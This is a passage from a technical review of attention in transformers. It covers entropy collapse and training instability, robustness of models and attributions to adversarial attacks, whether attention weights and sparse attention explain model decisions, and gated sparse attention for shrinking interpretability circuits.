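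Zhai and colleagues then lowered the temperature of an image model from 1 to 0.1 partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, during warmup (the early phase in which the learning rate rises gradually), entropy dropped sharply, the curvature of the loss passed the level at which training steps start to overshoot, and training became unstable. At epoch 50, the same change caused a smaller drop in entropy, and the model recovered, though its final accuracy was lower than without the change.

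Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix W with (γ/σ(W)) W, where σ(W) is the matrix's largest singular value and γ is a single learned number. The model can still learn any matrix it could before, but the matrix's largest singular value now changes only through γ, so it grows more smoothly. The ordinary image model diverged under seven of the eight tested combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup. With σReparam, it converged under all eight, at an average accuracy of 81.4 percent.

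With a simplified training recipe, σReparam reached 81.9 percent accuracy, while a version that fixed the largest singular value at 1 instead of learning it reached only 69.8 percent. High accuracy seems to depend on leaving the weights some room to grow.

### How newer models restrain their logits

Large models now often limit the logits more directly. There are several ways to do this:

- Query-key normalisation rescales queries and keys to a standard length before taking their dot product, then multiplies by learned factors.
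- Logit capping passes each logit through a curve that levels off at a chosen maximum.
- Query-key clipping shrinks a head's query and key weights when its logits get too large. Kimi K2, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, uses this method as part of its MuonClip optimiser, according to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026).

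None of these has to prevent sharp attention. One token among 128,000 gets half the weight if its logit is 11.8 higher than each of the others. A cap of 50, for example, would still allow a gap of almost 100 between two logits. With query-key normalisation and a single scale g, logits lie between −g and g, so a gap of 11.8 requires g to be at least 5.9.

As *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) explains, normalisation also has the drawback of giving every token in a head the same scale. A logit is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The query's length multiplies all of that token's logits, so it works like an inverse temperature. A long key, by contrast, can attract weight from many queries. During training, long keys make the matching queries grow and vice versa, which can make the logits grow uncontrollably.

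QUEST normalises only the keys. Each token can still control how sharply it attends, but no key can dominate the attention through its length alone. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, for image transformers of three sizes.

| Model | Standard attention | Query-key normalisation | QUEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 300 epochs | 72.6% | 71.6% | 73.4% |
| Base, 100 epochs | Training crashed | 79.0% | 79.7% |
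| Large, 100 epochs | Training crashed | 72.5% | 74.9% |

Query-key normalisation prevented the crashes in the larger models but reduced accuracy in the smallest, which trained well without it. With a newer training recipe, standard attention trained without trouble at both larger sizes, and QUEST's gain shrank to 0.5 points for the Base model and 0.2 for the Large.

### Whether low entropy causes the instability

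Zhai and colleagues' temperature experiment suggests that collapse causes instability, since they changed only the temperature. But a temperature of 0.1 also multiplies the factor 1/t in the Jacobian by ten, which can make gradients larger, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of low entropy. The success of σReparam doesn't separate them either, because σReparam controls every linear layer in the model, including those in the MLPs.

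Low entropy can also occur in a healthy model. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of collapse with almost the same entropy. In benign collapse, each token attends almost entirely to itself, so the attention layer applies the same linear map to every token and training continues normally. In malignant collapse, the kind Qi and colleagues saw when models crashed, the attention map is both sparse and low-rank, meaning that many tokens share nearly the same pattern of attention.

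They trace malignant collapse to the combined query-key matrix. In an image model that crashed, the matrix's largest singular value rose gradually, then shot up to around 200,000 as the loss diverged. Fewer than ten directions held nearly all of the matrix's strength, measured by its squared singular values, whereas in a successful run the strength was spread across all directions.

Their remedy reduces the learning rate for any training step that is too large compared with a weight matrix's largest singular value, and it doesn't measure entropy. With this rule, a small GPT model trained without warmup reached a loss of 2.840, compared with 2.848 for ordinary training with warmup. Ordinary training crashed without warmup.

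Qi and colleagues prove that a concentrated query-key matrix and low-rank inputs together are likely to produce a sparse, low-rank attention map, but they do not prove that such a map makes training crash. Attention sinks are a reason to doubt that it does. A head that gives the first token nearly all its weight at every position also has a sparse, low-rank map, and many successful language models contain such heads. The rapid growth of the query-key matrix therefore looks like a better explanation of the crashes than low entropy, which is often an effect of that growth.

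Other evidence is harder to interpret. *TQL* (2026) studies transformers that estimate the value of actions in reinforcement learning. As the models got larger, their attention entropy fell to nearly zero. In the two of five environments where entropy fell least, larger models performed slightly better than small ones. This is a correlation, so something else about those environments could explain both the smaller fall and the better performance. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* also lists a training failure that involves biased rounding errors in FlashAttention, so an attention layer can fail for numerical reasons too.

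Diffuse attention can destabilise training as well. According to *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, reinforcement learning only on tokens with diffuse attention is fragile, partly because their gradients align poorly with the update from all tokens together.

A more basic problem is rank collapse, in which repeated averaging makes all the tokens' vectors alike. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, trained image models without skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. On a ten-class task, accuracy was 64 percent with two layers but only 10 percent with twelve, which is no better than guessing.

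*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) connects both failures to the variance of the query and key weights at the start of training. Below a critical value, the model is prone to rank collapse, which skip connections can reduce. Above it, each token attends to a few others picked out by the random starting weights, and skip connections don't help. The head is then sharp before it has learned anything, so it is stuck with an arbitrary choice, unlike a head that becomes sharp because it has learned to attend to a useful token.

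### Attacks on images and text

QUEST also gives an example of how changing the input affects each model. The image shows several macaws, and the standard model relies mostly on those in the upper part. When Govindarajan and colleagues covered that part with noise, the standard model misclassified the image, although other macaws were still visible. The QUEST model had relied on the birds more evenly and still classified the image correctly.

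They then tested the smallest image model with four adversarial attacks, which search for tiny pixel changes that make a model fail. Auto attack is the most severe of the four because it combines several methods.

| Images | Standard attention | QUEST | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 72.5% | 73.3% | 0.8 |
| FGSM attack | 54.2% | 56.9% | 2.7 |
| PGD attack | 43.7% | 45.3% | 1.6 |
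| SPSA attack | 47.2% | 50.7% | 3.5 |
| Auto attack | 26.6% | 27.3% | 0.7 |

QUEST was more accurate in every row, but under Auto attack, the strongest attack, its advantage was no larger than on unchanged images. QUEST therefore improved robustness only to some of the weaker attacks.

A link between sharp attention and brittleness is even harder to find in text. Govindarajan and colleagues replaced 5 percent of the words in a text with a meaningless token, and perplexity nearly doubled both with standard attention and with QUEST. In a 90-million-parameter model, it rose from 28.9 to 55.0 with standard attention and from 28.5 to 54.5 with QUEST.

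These experiments don't show that sharp attention itself causes the weakness. A QUEST model can still attend sharply, because its query vectors can be any length. The evidence that it attends more evenly comes from maps that combine attention with gradients. In a larger model, those maps overlapped with the labelled objects by 54 percent, compared with 36 percent for standard attention.

A small artificial task suggests another explanation. A one-layer model had to find the one unusual vector in a sequence and report its label. In about half of the training examples, the researchers added a shortcut that made the vector easy to spot. Models with standard attention often learned only the shortcut, and the keys of the vectors that contained it kept getting longer. QUEST learned the correct rule in 58 percent of runs, more than any alternative. Its advantage may come mainly from learning more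 of the relevant features, which would protect it when an attack or a patch of noise removes one of them.

Govindarajan and colleagues compared only versions of softmax, so their results don't show how sparsemax or entmax would respond to the same attacks. The Jacobians suggest that they could be more or less vulnerable than softmax. Exact zeros completely block the effect of small changes to irrelevant tokens, but sparsemax reacts more strongly than softmax to changes among the tokens it keeps. An attacker who can push an irrelevant token over the threshold could also get the head to attend to it.

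### Explanations that change under attack

An attribution is a map of how much each part of the input contributed to an output, and some methods build one from attention weights. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) argues that entropy limits how robust these maps can be.

Their proposition concerns the lowest entropy that an attention layer can reach. The layer's sensitivity is the largest distance between its original attention map and any map an attacker could produce. Raising the minimum entropy leaves the attacker fewer maps to choose from, so the sensitivity can only stay the same or fall. When the minimum equals the entropy of uniform attention, only the uniform map is left and the sensitivity is zero. Zhai and colleagues' bound gives this minimum, which falls as the query and key weights grow.

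The proposition assumes normalised attention and a fixed number of tokens. It also describes the worst case over all maps with enough entropy, while a real attacker can reach only the maps that small changes to the input produce. The limit is also loose. In a row of 196 tokens, a minimum entropy of 2.3 nats, or ten effective tokens, still allows one token to have 68 percent of the weight if the others share the rest evenly. An attack could move that 68 percent to a different token without breaking the limit. Even a minimum of 5.0 nats allows 12 percent on one token.

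Mehrpanah and colleagues tested the idea on an image transformer, using photographs from ten classes. For each image, they searched for the small change that would turn the attribution map farthest from its original direction. Sensitivity is 0 if the direction never changes. Attention rollout combines the attention maps of all the layers.

| Training method | Average entropy (maximum 5.27) | Sensitivity, last layer's attention | Sensitivity, attention rollout |
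|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.26 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial training | 5.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 5.02 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| High learning rate | 5.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

The methods with lower entropy mostly had more sensitive maps, as the proposition suggests. High learning rates and gradient penalties had made gradient-based explanations of the same kind of model more robust, but they did not do the same for attention. However, all four models attend almost uniformly. An entropy of 5.02 nats corresponds to about 151 effective tokens out of 195, so the experiment compares very diffuse attention with slightly less diffuse attention.

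Average entropy is also a poor substitute for the lowest possible entropy. In a smaller model trained on smaller images, average entropy was within 0.0001 nats of the maximum, yet the last layer's map had a sensitivity of 0.91. An attack can apparently concentrate attention that was almost uniform. Mehrpanah and colleagues show an example in which most of the weight moves to a single image patch.

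The test also doesn't strictly isolate explanations that change while outputs stay the same. The attack includes a small penalty for changing the model's predicted probabilities, but it doesn't force the prediction to stay fixed. Some of the changes in the maps could therefore reflect real changes in what the model computed.

To check whether normalisation was responsible, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax with attention whose weights don't have to sum to one. A high learning rate now reduced the sensitivity of the last layer's map from 0.47 to 0.33, and that of attention rollout from 0.29 to 0.17. But 0.33 is more than twice the figure for ordinary softmax. For a third method, which multiplies attention by gradients, sensitivity rose from 0.73 to 1.01. The improvement also depended on using the GELU function to compute the weights. With two alternatives, lower entropy again went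 with higher sensitivity.

Raising the softmax temperature would make the maps more stable, but Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that it also pushes them towards uniform attention, which doesn't show what parts of the image mattered.

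## Whether sparse weights show which inputs mattered

An attention map can be stable under attack and still give the wrong idea of which words a model used. Sparse attention seems to solve this problem, because a word with a weight of exactly zero should have played no part in the output, so the few remaining words should explain it. Whether this works depends on what attention weights show, which researchers have disputed since 2019.

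### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly tested BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions. In these models, a single attention mechanism combines the vectors for all the words into one vector, and a final layer turns that vector into a prediction.

"Attention Is Not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measure is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input vector. The leave-one-out measure is how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. The comparison used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On 20News, where the task was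 to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, τ with gradients was only about 0.1. The two importance measures usually agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either.

In a second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained network fixed. In one negative review, the model attended to the word "waste", but they found other weights that favoured "was" and gave practically the same prediction. For many texts, they found weights almost as different from the original as possible that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. Such alternatives were somewhat harder to find when attention was sharp, with a large weight on one word, but the trend was weak. The main exception was patients with diabetes, whose hospital notes contain a few words that nearly settle the diagnosis, and for these patients changing the weights did change the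 prediction.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the freedom to change attention weights without changing the output. In a two-class model, the final layer reduces the combined vector to one number, so each word contributes its weight times a number fixed for that word. A review of 179 words has 179 weights, with only two constraints. The weights must sum to one, and the contributions must sum to the same total as before. That leaves 177 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output.

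Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, and perhaps no trained attention mechanism would produce them. So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to copy the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. This succeeded on IMDb, where the second network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. The average distance between the two networks' attention weights was 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69.

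Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the two sets of weights were equally useful. A simpler network, which processes each word separately, classified the reviews using attention weights fixed in advance. It scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second network's weights. So ordinary training does put weight on informative words. But this doesn't show that the original network relied on those words, and the second network shows that an equally accurate model can have very different attention weights. They concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

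They also replaced the learned weights with equal ones in the BiLSTM itself. On 20News and on SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews, this lowered F1 by less than one point. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped 20News from their later tests and called SST borderline.

Later results limit the case against attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train the same kind of second network for question answering and sentence inference, but could not get it to attend differently. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) compares only the "effective" part of the weights, which leaves out whatever has no effect on the output. When an adversary kept the predictions close to the originals, the effective weights stayed close too.

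Jain and Wallace named hard, sparse attention as a promising alternative. If a model selects a few inputs and receives nothing else, its output must depend on them. This argument holds only if attention selects the inputs themselves, but it usually selects hidden states, which can combine information from many inputs.

### Why a weight is not an influence

An attention weight applies to a vector inside the model, and a BiLSTM or transformer has usually mixed information from many words into each vector before attention combines them. If a review contains "not good", the vector at "good" may already contain information from "not". Attention can then give the vector at "not" a weight of zero, even though deleting the word would change the prediction.

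Jain and Wallace found evidence that attention agrees less with gradients when the encoder mixes information across words. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the average τ between the two rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on IMDb and from about 0.1 to 0.65 on 20News.

How much a token adds to a head's output depends on the size of its value vector as well as its attention weight. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of the vector that each token adds. This length is the attention weight times the length of the token's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. They applied the measure to BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia.

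The measure confirms that BERT's separator token, an attention sink, contributes little despite its large weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.69 between its attention weight and vector length, so a large weight usually went with a short vector. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06). But common words had much shorter vectors than rare ones and about the same weights, so they contributed less, which an attention map doesn't show.

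The correction also helped in a test with known answers. Kobayashi and colleagues used attention in a German-to-English translation model to work out which German word matched each English one. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent with weights alone and 25.0 percent with the corrected measure, compared with 28.4 and 21.0 percent for two specialised alignment programs. Choosing the right layer mattered far more than the correction. Averaged across all layers, the error rate was 68.5 percent with weights alone and 60.4 percent with the corrected measure.

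Sparsemax changes only the attention weights, not the value vectors they multiply. It can give a weight of 1 to a token whose value vector is nearly zero, so the attention map looks perfectly selective even though the token adds almost nothing to the head's output. Measuring the value vector's length shows this, but not which earlier words contributed to the vector or whether later layers use it.

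### Comparing softmax with sparsemax

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) directly tested whether sparse weights can be traced back to a few input words. They trained BiLSTMs and two-layer transformers with one head per layer on IMDb, SST and 20News. Each model used softmax, sparsemax or sparsegen, an adjustable version of sparsemax in which a larger λ gives more zeros.

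They first measured how many input words influence each internal vector. For each vector, they took the gradient of its length with respect to every input word and rescaled the results to sum to one. They then computed the normalised entropy, which is 0 if a single word has all the influence and 1 if all words have equal influence.

| Model | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
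| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

SST sentences average 19 words. At that length, a value of 0.63 corresponds to about six equally influential words, and 0.73 to nearly nine. In an IMDb review of 179 words, 0.72 corresponds to about 42. A single selected vector therefore reflects the influence of multiple words, with or without sparsemax.

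Meister and colleagues also suggest that sparse attention may encourage the model to mix words more. The table doesn't support this, since sparsemax lowered the entropy in five of the six comparisons and raised it by only 0.01 in the other.

The second measurement leaves out the internal vectors and uses entropy to measure how widely influence on the final prediction is spread over the input words. If sparse attention led the model to rely on a few words, this entropy should be low. Meister and colleagues report that it stayed high for all models and settings. They also write that it rises as attention gets sparser, but their own correlations contradict this. All six correlations between λ and the entropy are negative, from −0.41 to −0.94, and a larger λ means sparser attention, so the entropy falls as attention gets sparser.

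Either the sentence is wrong or the signs in the table are. If the table is right, sparser attention went with somewhat more concentrated influence, which contradicts the paper's message and mildly favours sparse attention. If the sentence is right, sparsity made matters worse by spreading influence more widely. A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the change in either case. The findings that influence remained widely spread and that internal vectors mix many words hold either way, but the claim that sparsity spreads influence more widely holds only if the sentence is right.

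The third measurement repeats Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with importance. In the IMDb transformer, the correlation τ between attention and gradients fell from 0.67 with softmax to 0.44 with sparsemax. τ fell in four of the six combinations of architecture and dataset, but rose from 0.25 to 0.45 in the BiLSTM on SST. When leave-one-out was used to measure importance, τ fell in three cases and rose in three. Meister and colleagues nevertheless found a downward trend on IMDb as λ increased, and took this to suggest that sparsity may make explanations less faithful.

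Part of that fall may come from the statistic used, τ-b, a version of Kendall's τ that can't reach 1 if one ranking has ties and the other doesn't. All words with zero weight are tied. Suppose a model gives weight to only three of ten words, and those three are the most important, in the right order. If the importance scores have no ties, τ-b is only 0.73.

The limit is much lower in longer texts. Treviso and Martins trained a sparsemax classifier on IMDb that kept about 13 words on average. If a model keeps 13 of 179 words, τ-b can't exceed 0.37. Meister and colleagues' sparsemax BiLSTM scored 0.31 on IMDb, and their softmax BiLSTM 0.36. Unless the sparsemax model kept many more than 13 words, its ranking may have been close to the best possible, so its lower score doesn't show that its weights were less faithful.

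Ties instead raise τ when attention is compared with the importance of the internal vectors. A vector with zero weight normally has no effect on the output, so both rankings tie at the same places. In the BiLSTMs, τ between attention and gradients was 0.77 to 0.80 with softmax and 0.97 or 0.98 with sparsemax. Sparse attention therefore identifies the vectors that this kind of model uses, though partly by construction, but not the words those vectors came from.

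### Guessing the output from a few words

Treviso and Martins reached a more favourable result by testing whether an explanation lets someone else predict the model's output. In their setup, a classifier labels a text, and an explainer selects a few of the words, for example those with the largest attention weights. A second model, a simple linear classifier, receives these words in no particular order and predicts the first classifier's label. The success rate is the percentage of correct predictions.

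| Dataset | Words sent | Random words | Softmax | Entmax (α = 1.5) | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5 | 69.4% | 84.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| IMDb | 10 | 67.3% | 93.1% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| AG News | 10 | 92.4% | 97.6% | 97.3% | 95.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 10 | 58.3% | 81.0% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| SNLI | 4 | 75.8% | 78.7% | 80.2% | 82.9% |

The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the second model always receives the whole second sentence. This is why it does well even with random words from the first sentence.

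Sparsemax beat softmax on four of the five datasets, but the margin exceeded 1.5 points only on SNLI. Treviso and Martins warn that success rates are comparable only between explainers of the same classifier. Each attention function here belongs to a different classifier, so a higher rate could mean that the classifier is easier to imitate rather than that its explanations are better.

Exact zeros can also determine how many words to send, which removes the need to choose a number in advance. On IMDb, an average of 13 words had nonzero weight with sparsemax and 28 with entmax. Sending all of them gave success rates of 93.2 and 92.6 percent, slightly below those for the top ten words, so the message was no more informative.

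Treviso and Martins then replaced the second model with two human annotators, who guessed each text's label from the selected words. They did this for 200 texts from IMDb, with five words per text, and 200 from SNLI, with four words per text.

| Attention function | IMDb, people | SNLI, people | SNLI, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 89.3% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Entmax (α = 1.5) | 89.3% | 70.0% | 81.5% |
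| Sparsemax | 89.0% | 68.3% | 88.0% |

On IMDb, the attention function made almost no difference to how well people did. On SNLI, sparsemax was best for the linear model but worst for people. People did better on SNLI when they saw every word with nonzero weight, scoring 72.3 percent with sparsemax and 75.3 percent with entmax, but these messages were two to three times as long.

In the same experiment, Treviso and Martins trained another explainer together with the linear model, specifically to make the guesses succeed. On SNLI, this explainer sent fewer than three words on average, and the linear model guessed right 93.5 percent of the time, while people did so only 58.0 percent of the time. The words seem to have worked partly as a code that the linear model had learned and people had not. On IMDb, where a word such as "awful" makes the answer obvious to anyone, people guessed right 96.8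 percent of the time with the same method.

### Images with a known relevant part

In both of these studies, no one knew for certain which words should have mattered. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) avoided this problem by using images built so that the relevant part was known. Each image is a mosaic of nine small photographs. One shows a car, a plane or a bird, and the model must say which. The other eight show things from seven irrelevant classes, such as frogs and horses.

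A focus network scores each photograph separately, and the attention function turns the scores into weights. A second network classifies the weighted average. The training data give each mosaic's label but don't identify the relevant photograph. Pandey and colleagues measured how often the relevant photograph received the highest score ("correct focus" in the table). They tested models that average raw pixels and models that average features from the focus network's sixth layer.

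| Attention function | Accuracy, pixels | Correct focus, pixels | Accuracy, sixth layer | Correct focus, sixth layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 95.4% | 83.6% |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 95.1% | 91.3% |
| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 74.5% | 86.5% |

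Sparsemax improved correct focus by almost 12 points without reducing accuracy when the model averaged pixels, but the advantage disappeared when it averaged features. The entropy penalty, which rewards sharp weights during training, made attention sharper in both settings but not more accurate.

Hard attention passes only the highest-scoring photograph to the classifier. At the sixth layer, its accuracy dropped to 74.45 percent, while its correct focus was about the same as softmax's. It chose the relevant photograph more often than it gave the right label, so poor selection can't fully explain the drop.

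Spherical softmax squares each score and divides by the sum of the squares. At the sixth layer, it had the best focus of the five methods and the most diffuse weights, with an average entropy of 1.27 nats, compared with 1.13 for softmax and 0.71 for sparsemax. A model can therefore rank the right input first without concentrating its weight on it.

Pandey and colleagues also show how a model can be accurate while attending to the wrong thing. Suppose the focus network scores cars and planes above the irrelevant photographs, but birds below them. When a mosaic contains a bird, the model attends to an irrelevant photograph instead, such as a frog. The classifier can learn to label the frog "bird", so the model gets every answer right even though its focus is wrong for a third of the mosaics. In a small artificial example, ordinary training produced almost exactly this result, with 100 percent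 accuracy and about 67 percent correct focus. Making the weights sparser would not correct the focus, and it would make the wrong choice look more decisive.

The paper's appendix reports an even more extreme result, in which hard attention on artificial data reached 97 percent accuracy with only 12 percent correct focus. These figures are hard to reconcile with the method as described. If only the chosen segment reaches the classifier, an irrelevant segment can at best serve as a sign for one of the three classes. That would add at most 33 points to the 12, so accuracy should be no higher than about 45 percent. Either information about the relevant segment reached the classifier in some other way, or one of the figures is wrong.

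### Why the tests disagree

The studies apply attention to different things. In the mosaics, the focus network processes each photograph separately, so each weight belongs to one photograph, even at the sixth layer. In Meister and colleagues' models, each weight belongs to a vector that mixes many words. The results are compatible because sparse weights can help locate the relevant input when each weight belongs to a single input, but fail to when it belongs to a mixture. Jain and Wallace's higher correlations for separately processed words fit this explanation.

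The tests also measure different things. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative because of "boring" but attends to "waste". The explanation would pass Treviso and Martins' test, because their linear model would still predict "negative" from "waste". It would fail a leave-one-out test, because deleting "waste" changes nothing. Leave-one-out can also miss words that mattered. If the review contains both "boring" and "dull" and the classifier uses both, deleting either one may change little.

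The choice of datasets weakens all the text results. On two of Meister and colleagues' three datasets, equal weights work almost as well as learned ones. Sparse attention could reveal little there, because performance hardly depended on how the model weighted the inputs. The text models were also small classifiers. Large language models mix information between positions in dozens of layers, which should make it harder to trace a weight in a late layer back to a word.

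### Attention weights in large language models

Attention weights in large language models can still predict which parts of a prompt matter, if one learns which heads to rely on. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. Their method gives each head a coefficient:

score of a passage = sum over all heads of (coefficient × the head's attention weight on the passage)

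To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 example texts and removed random sets of tokens from each one 32 times. After each removal, they measured how much less likely the model became to produce its original response. The coefficients are the values that best predict these effects. For a new text, the method needs only the attention weights, and computing the scores takes less than half as long as running the model once.

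Averaging the weights over all heads worked poorly, especially for Phi-3.5-mini. The learned combination was consistently better, and about as accurate as methods that remove many sets of tokens from every new text. It also worked when Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients on general instructions and tested them on other tasks. When they used the scores to discard less important passages before a model answered a question, its answers improved.

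One of their examples shows why the choice of head matters. Phi-3.5-mini had to find one kicker's shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. A head in layer 19 attended strongly to 27, 21 and 25, the distances of the kicker's three field goals. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words. Anyone who looked only at a head from layer 6 or 25 would have got the wrong explanation, however sharp its weights were.

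These results support Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that trained weights contain information about influence. They don't show that sparse weights contain more of it, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not vary sparsity. Researchers could test this directly by applying the same method to pairs of language models, one trained with softmax and the other with entmax, such as those of Gonçalves and colleagues, and comparing how well each model's weights predict the effects of removing words.

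Such a test would need more than one measure of success. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares ways of scoring input words in language models and finds that the kind of explanation that scores best depends on the test. Some methods find a small set of words that is enough to support the output, while others find a broad set whose removal does the most damage. Sparse weights seem better suited to finding the small set, since a short list can be sufficient and still omit other words that mattered.

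*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls diffuse attention patterns difficult to interpret and audit, and lists interpretable patterns as the benefit of training for sparse attention. Fewer connections are easier to inspect, but Meister and colleagues' results are a good reason not to read the remaining ones as a list of the words that mattered. Draye and colleagues instead test sparse attention at the level of circuits, and report explanations with orders of magnitude fewer components.

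## Hard gates on attention and the size of circuits

In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a revised version of their 2025 paper, Draye, Lei and colleagues take a trained language model and train it further until it uses almost none of its attention edges. They then search both the original and the sparse model for the circuits behind simple tasks. If the sparse model predicts text nearly as well and its circuits are much smaller, researchers have less to explain.

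### A gate on every edge

Every attention edge gets a gate, which is either open (1) or closed (0). The method has four parts:

1. The gate opens with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), where the score is the raw product of query and key. A closed gate sets the edge's softmax weight to zero.
2. A random draw has no gradient, so training couldn't normally adjust the probability. The Gumbel trick solves this by adding random noise to the score and opening the gate if the total is above zero. When training computes gradients, it replaces this abrupt switch with a smooth curve. A closed edge therefore still gets a gradient, unlike a token below the sparsemax threshold.
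3. Training adds up the opening probabilities of all the edges in all layers. The sum is the expected number of open edges, which training tries to reduce.
4. A multiplier, λ, holds the prediction loss at a chosen target. Training minimises

expected open edges + λ × (prediction loss − target loss)

and λ rises when the loss is above the target and falls when it is below. The pressure to close edges therefore grows until predictions start to suffer. When the loss of one model spiked after about 100,000 training steps, the pressure eased automatically and the model recovered.

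Draye and colleagues argue against the simpler rule of keeping a fixed number of top-scoring tokens, because heads need different numbers in different contexts.

The gate uses the raw score, while softmax uses the score divided by √d, which is 8 in GPT-2. A raw score of 4 opens the gate 98 percent of the time and a raw score of −4 opens it 2 percent of the time, but the corresponding softmax logits are only 0.5 and −0.5. An edge that is nearly always open can therefore differ from one that is nearly always closed by just 1 in the softmax logit.

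A head can switch off by making all its raw scores strongly negative, which closes nearly every gate. It therefore no longer needs an attention sink, and the sinks mostly disappear. In ordinary GPT-2, the first token's share of attention rises after the early layers and stays high. In the gated version, the first token gets attention mainly in the first three layers and almost none from layer 5 on (counting from 0).

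### The world model behind the method

The gates and the multiplier come from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), which presents a world model (a network that predicts how a scene will change). Each token represents one object, and an open edge should mean that one object affects another at that moment. For example, two billiard balls should have an open edge between them when they are about to collide, but not when they are far apart.

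Lei and colleagues checked the learned edges against reference edges. In two simulated environments, they knew which objects affected which. For real traffic, they used people's subjective judgments of which vehicles mattered. The table shows the number of differences between the learned and reference edges, so lower is better.

| Environment | Edge errors, gated | Edge errors, ordinary transformer | Prediction error, gated | Prediction error, ordinary transformer |
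|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong game | 1.51 | 6.37 | 8.60 | 8.83 |
| Physics simulation | 1.17 | 6.29 | 246.6 | 265.5 |
| Traffic | 6.84 | 10.6 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The gated model's edges were much more accurate than the ordinary transformer's, at about the same prediction error. Lei and colleagues gave the ordinary transformer an advantage by choosing the cut-off on its softmax weights that made its edges best match the reference edges.

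This is good evidence that gates can find real dependencies, but it comes from an easier setting than language. In this setting, each token starts out as a separate object, whereas in a language model a token's vector soon mixes information from many words.

SPARTAN also has a stricter penalty. It counts paths through all the layers by multiplying the layers' matrices of open edges, after adding the identity matrix to each because a token always keeps its own information. If ten tokens send information to one token in the first layer, and that token sends information to ten others in the second, there are 20 edges but 120 paths. Draye and colleagues penalise only the edges, so their models can still pass information through a few tokens with many connections and incur little penalty.

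### How many edges stay open

Draye and colleagues gave extra training to GPT-2 small and the open model OLMo-7B. GPT-2 had an original loss of 3.48 and a target of 3.50, and ended at 3.501 with 0.22 percent of its edges open. OLMo-7B had an original loss of 2.24 and a target of 2.29, and ended at 2.287 with 0.44 percent open. The extra training raised perplexity only slightly, by about 2 percent for GPT-2 and 5 percent for OLMo-7B.

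The number of open edges these percentages represent depends on the length of the text. GPT-2's training sequences had 64 tokens, which form 2,080 pairs after the mask excludes later tokens. If the 0.22 percent refers to these pairs, each head has about five open edges for the whole sequence. If it refers to all 64 × 64 pairs, each head has about nine. The table gives the average number of open edges per token per head under both ways of counting, and includes a later test on Llama 3.2 1B, a model with a longer context.

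| Model | Tokens in sequence | Edges open | Open edges per token and head, allowed pairs | Open edges per token and head, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 0.22% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 0.44% | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | about 0.4% | 16 | 33 |

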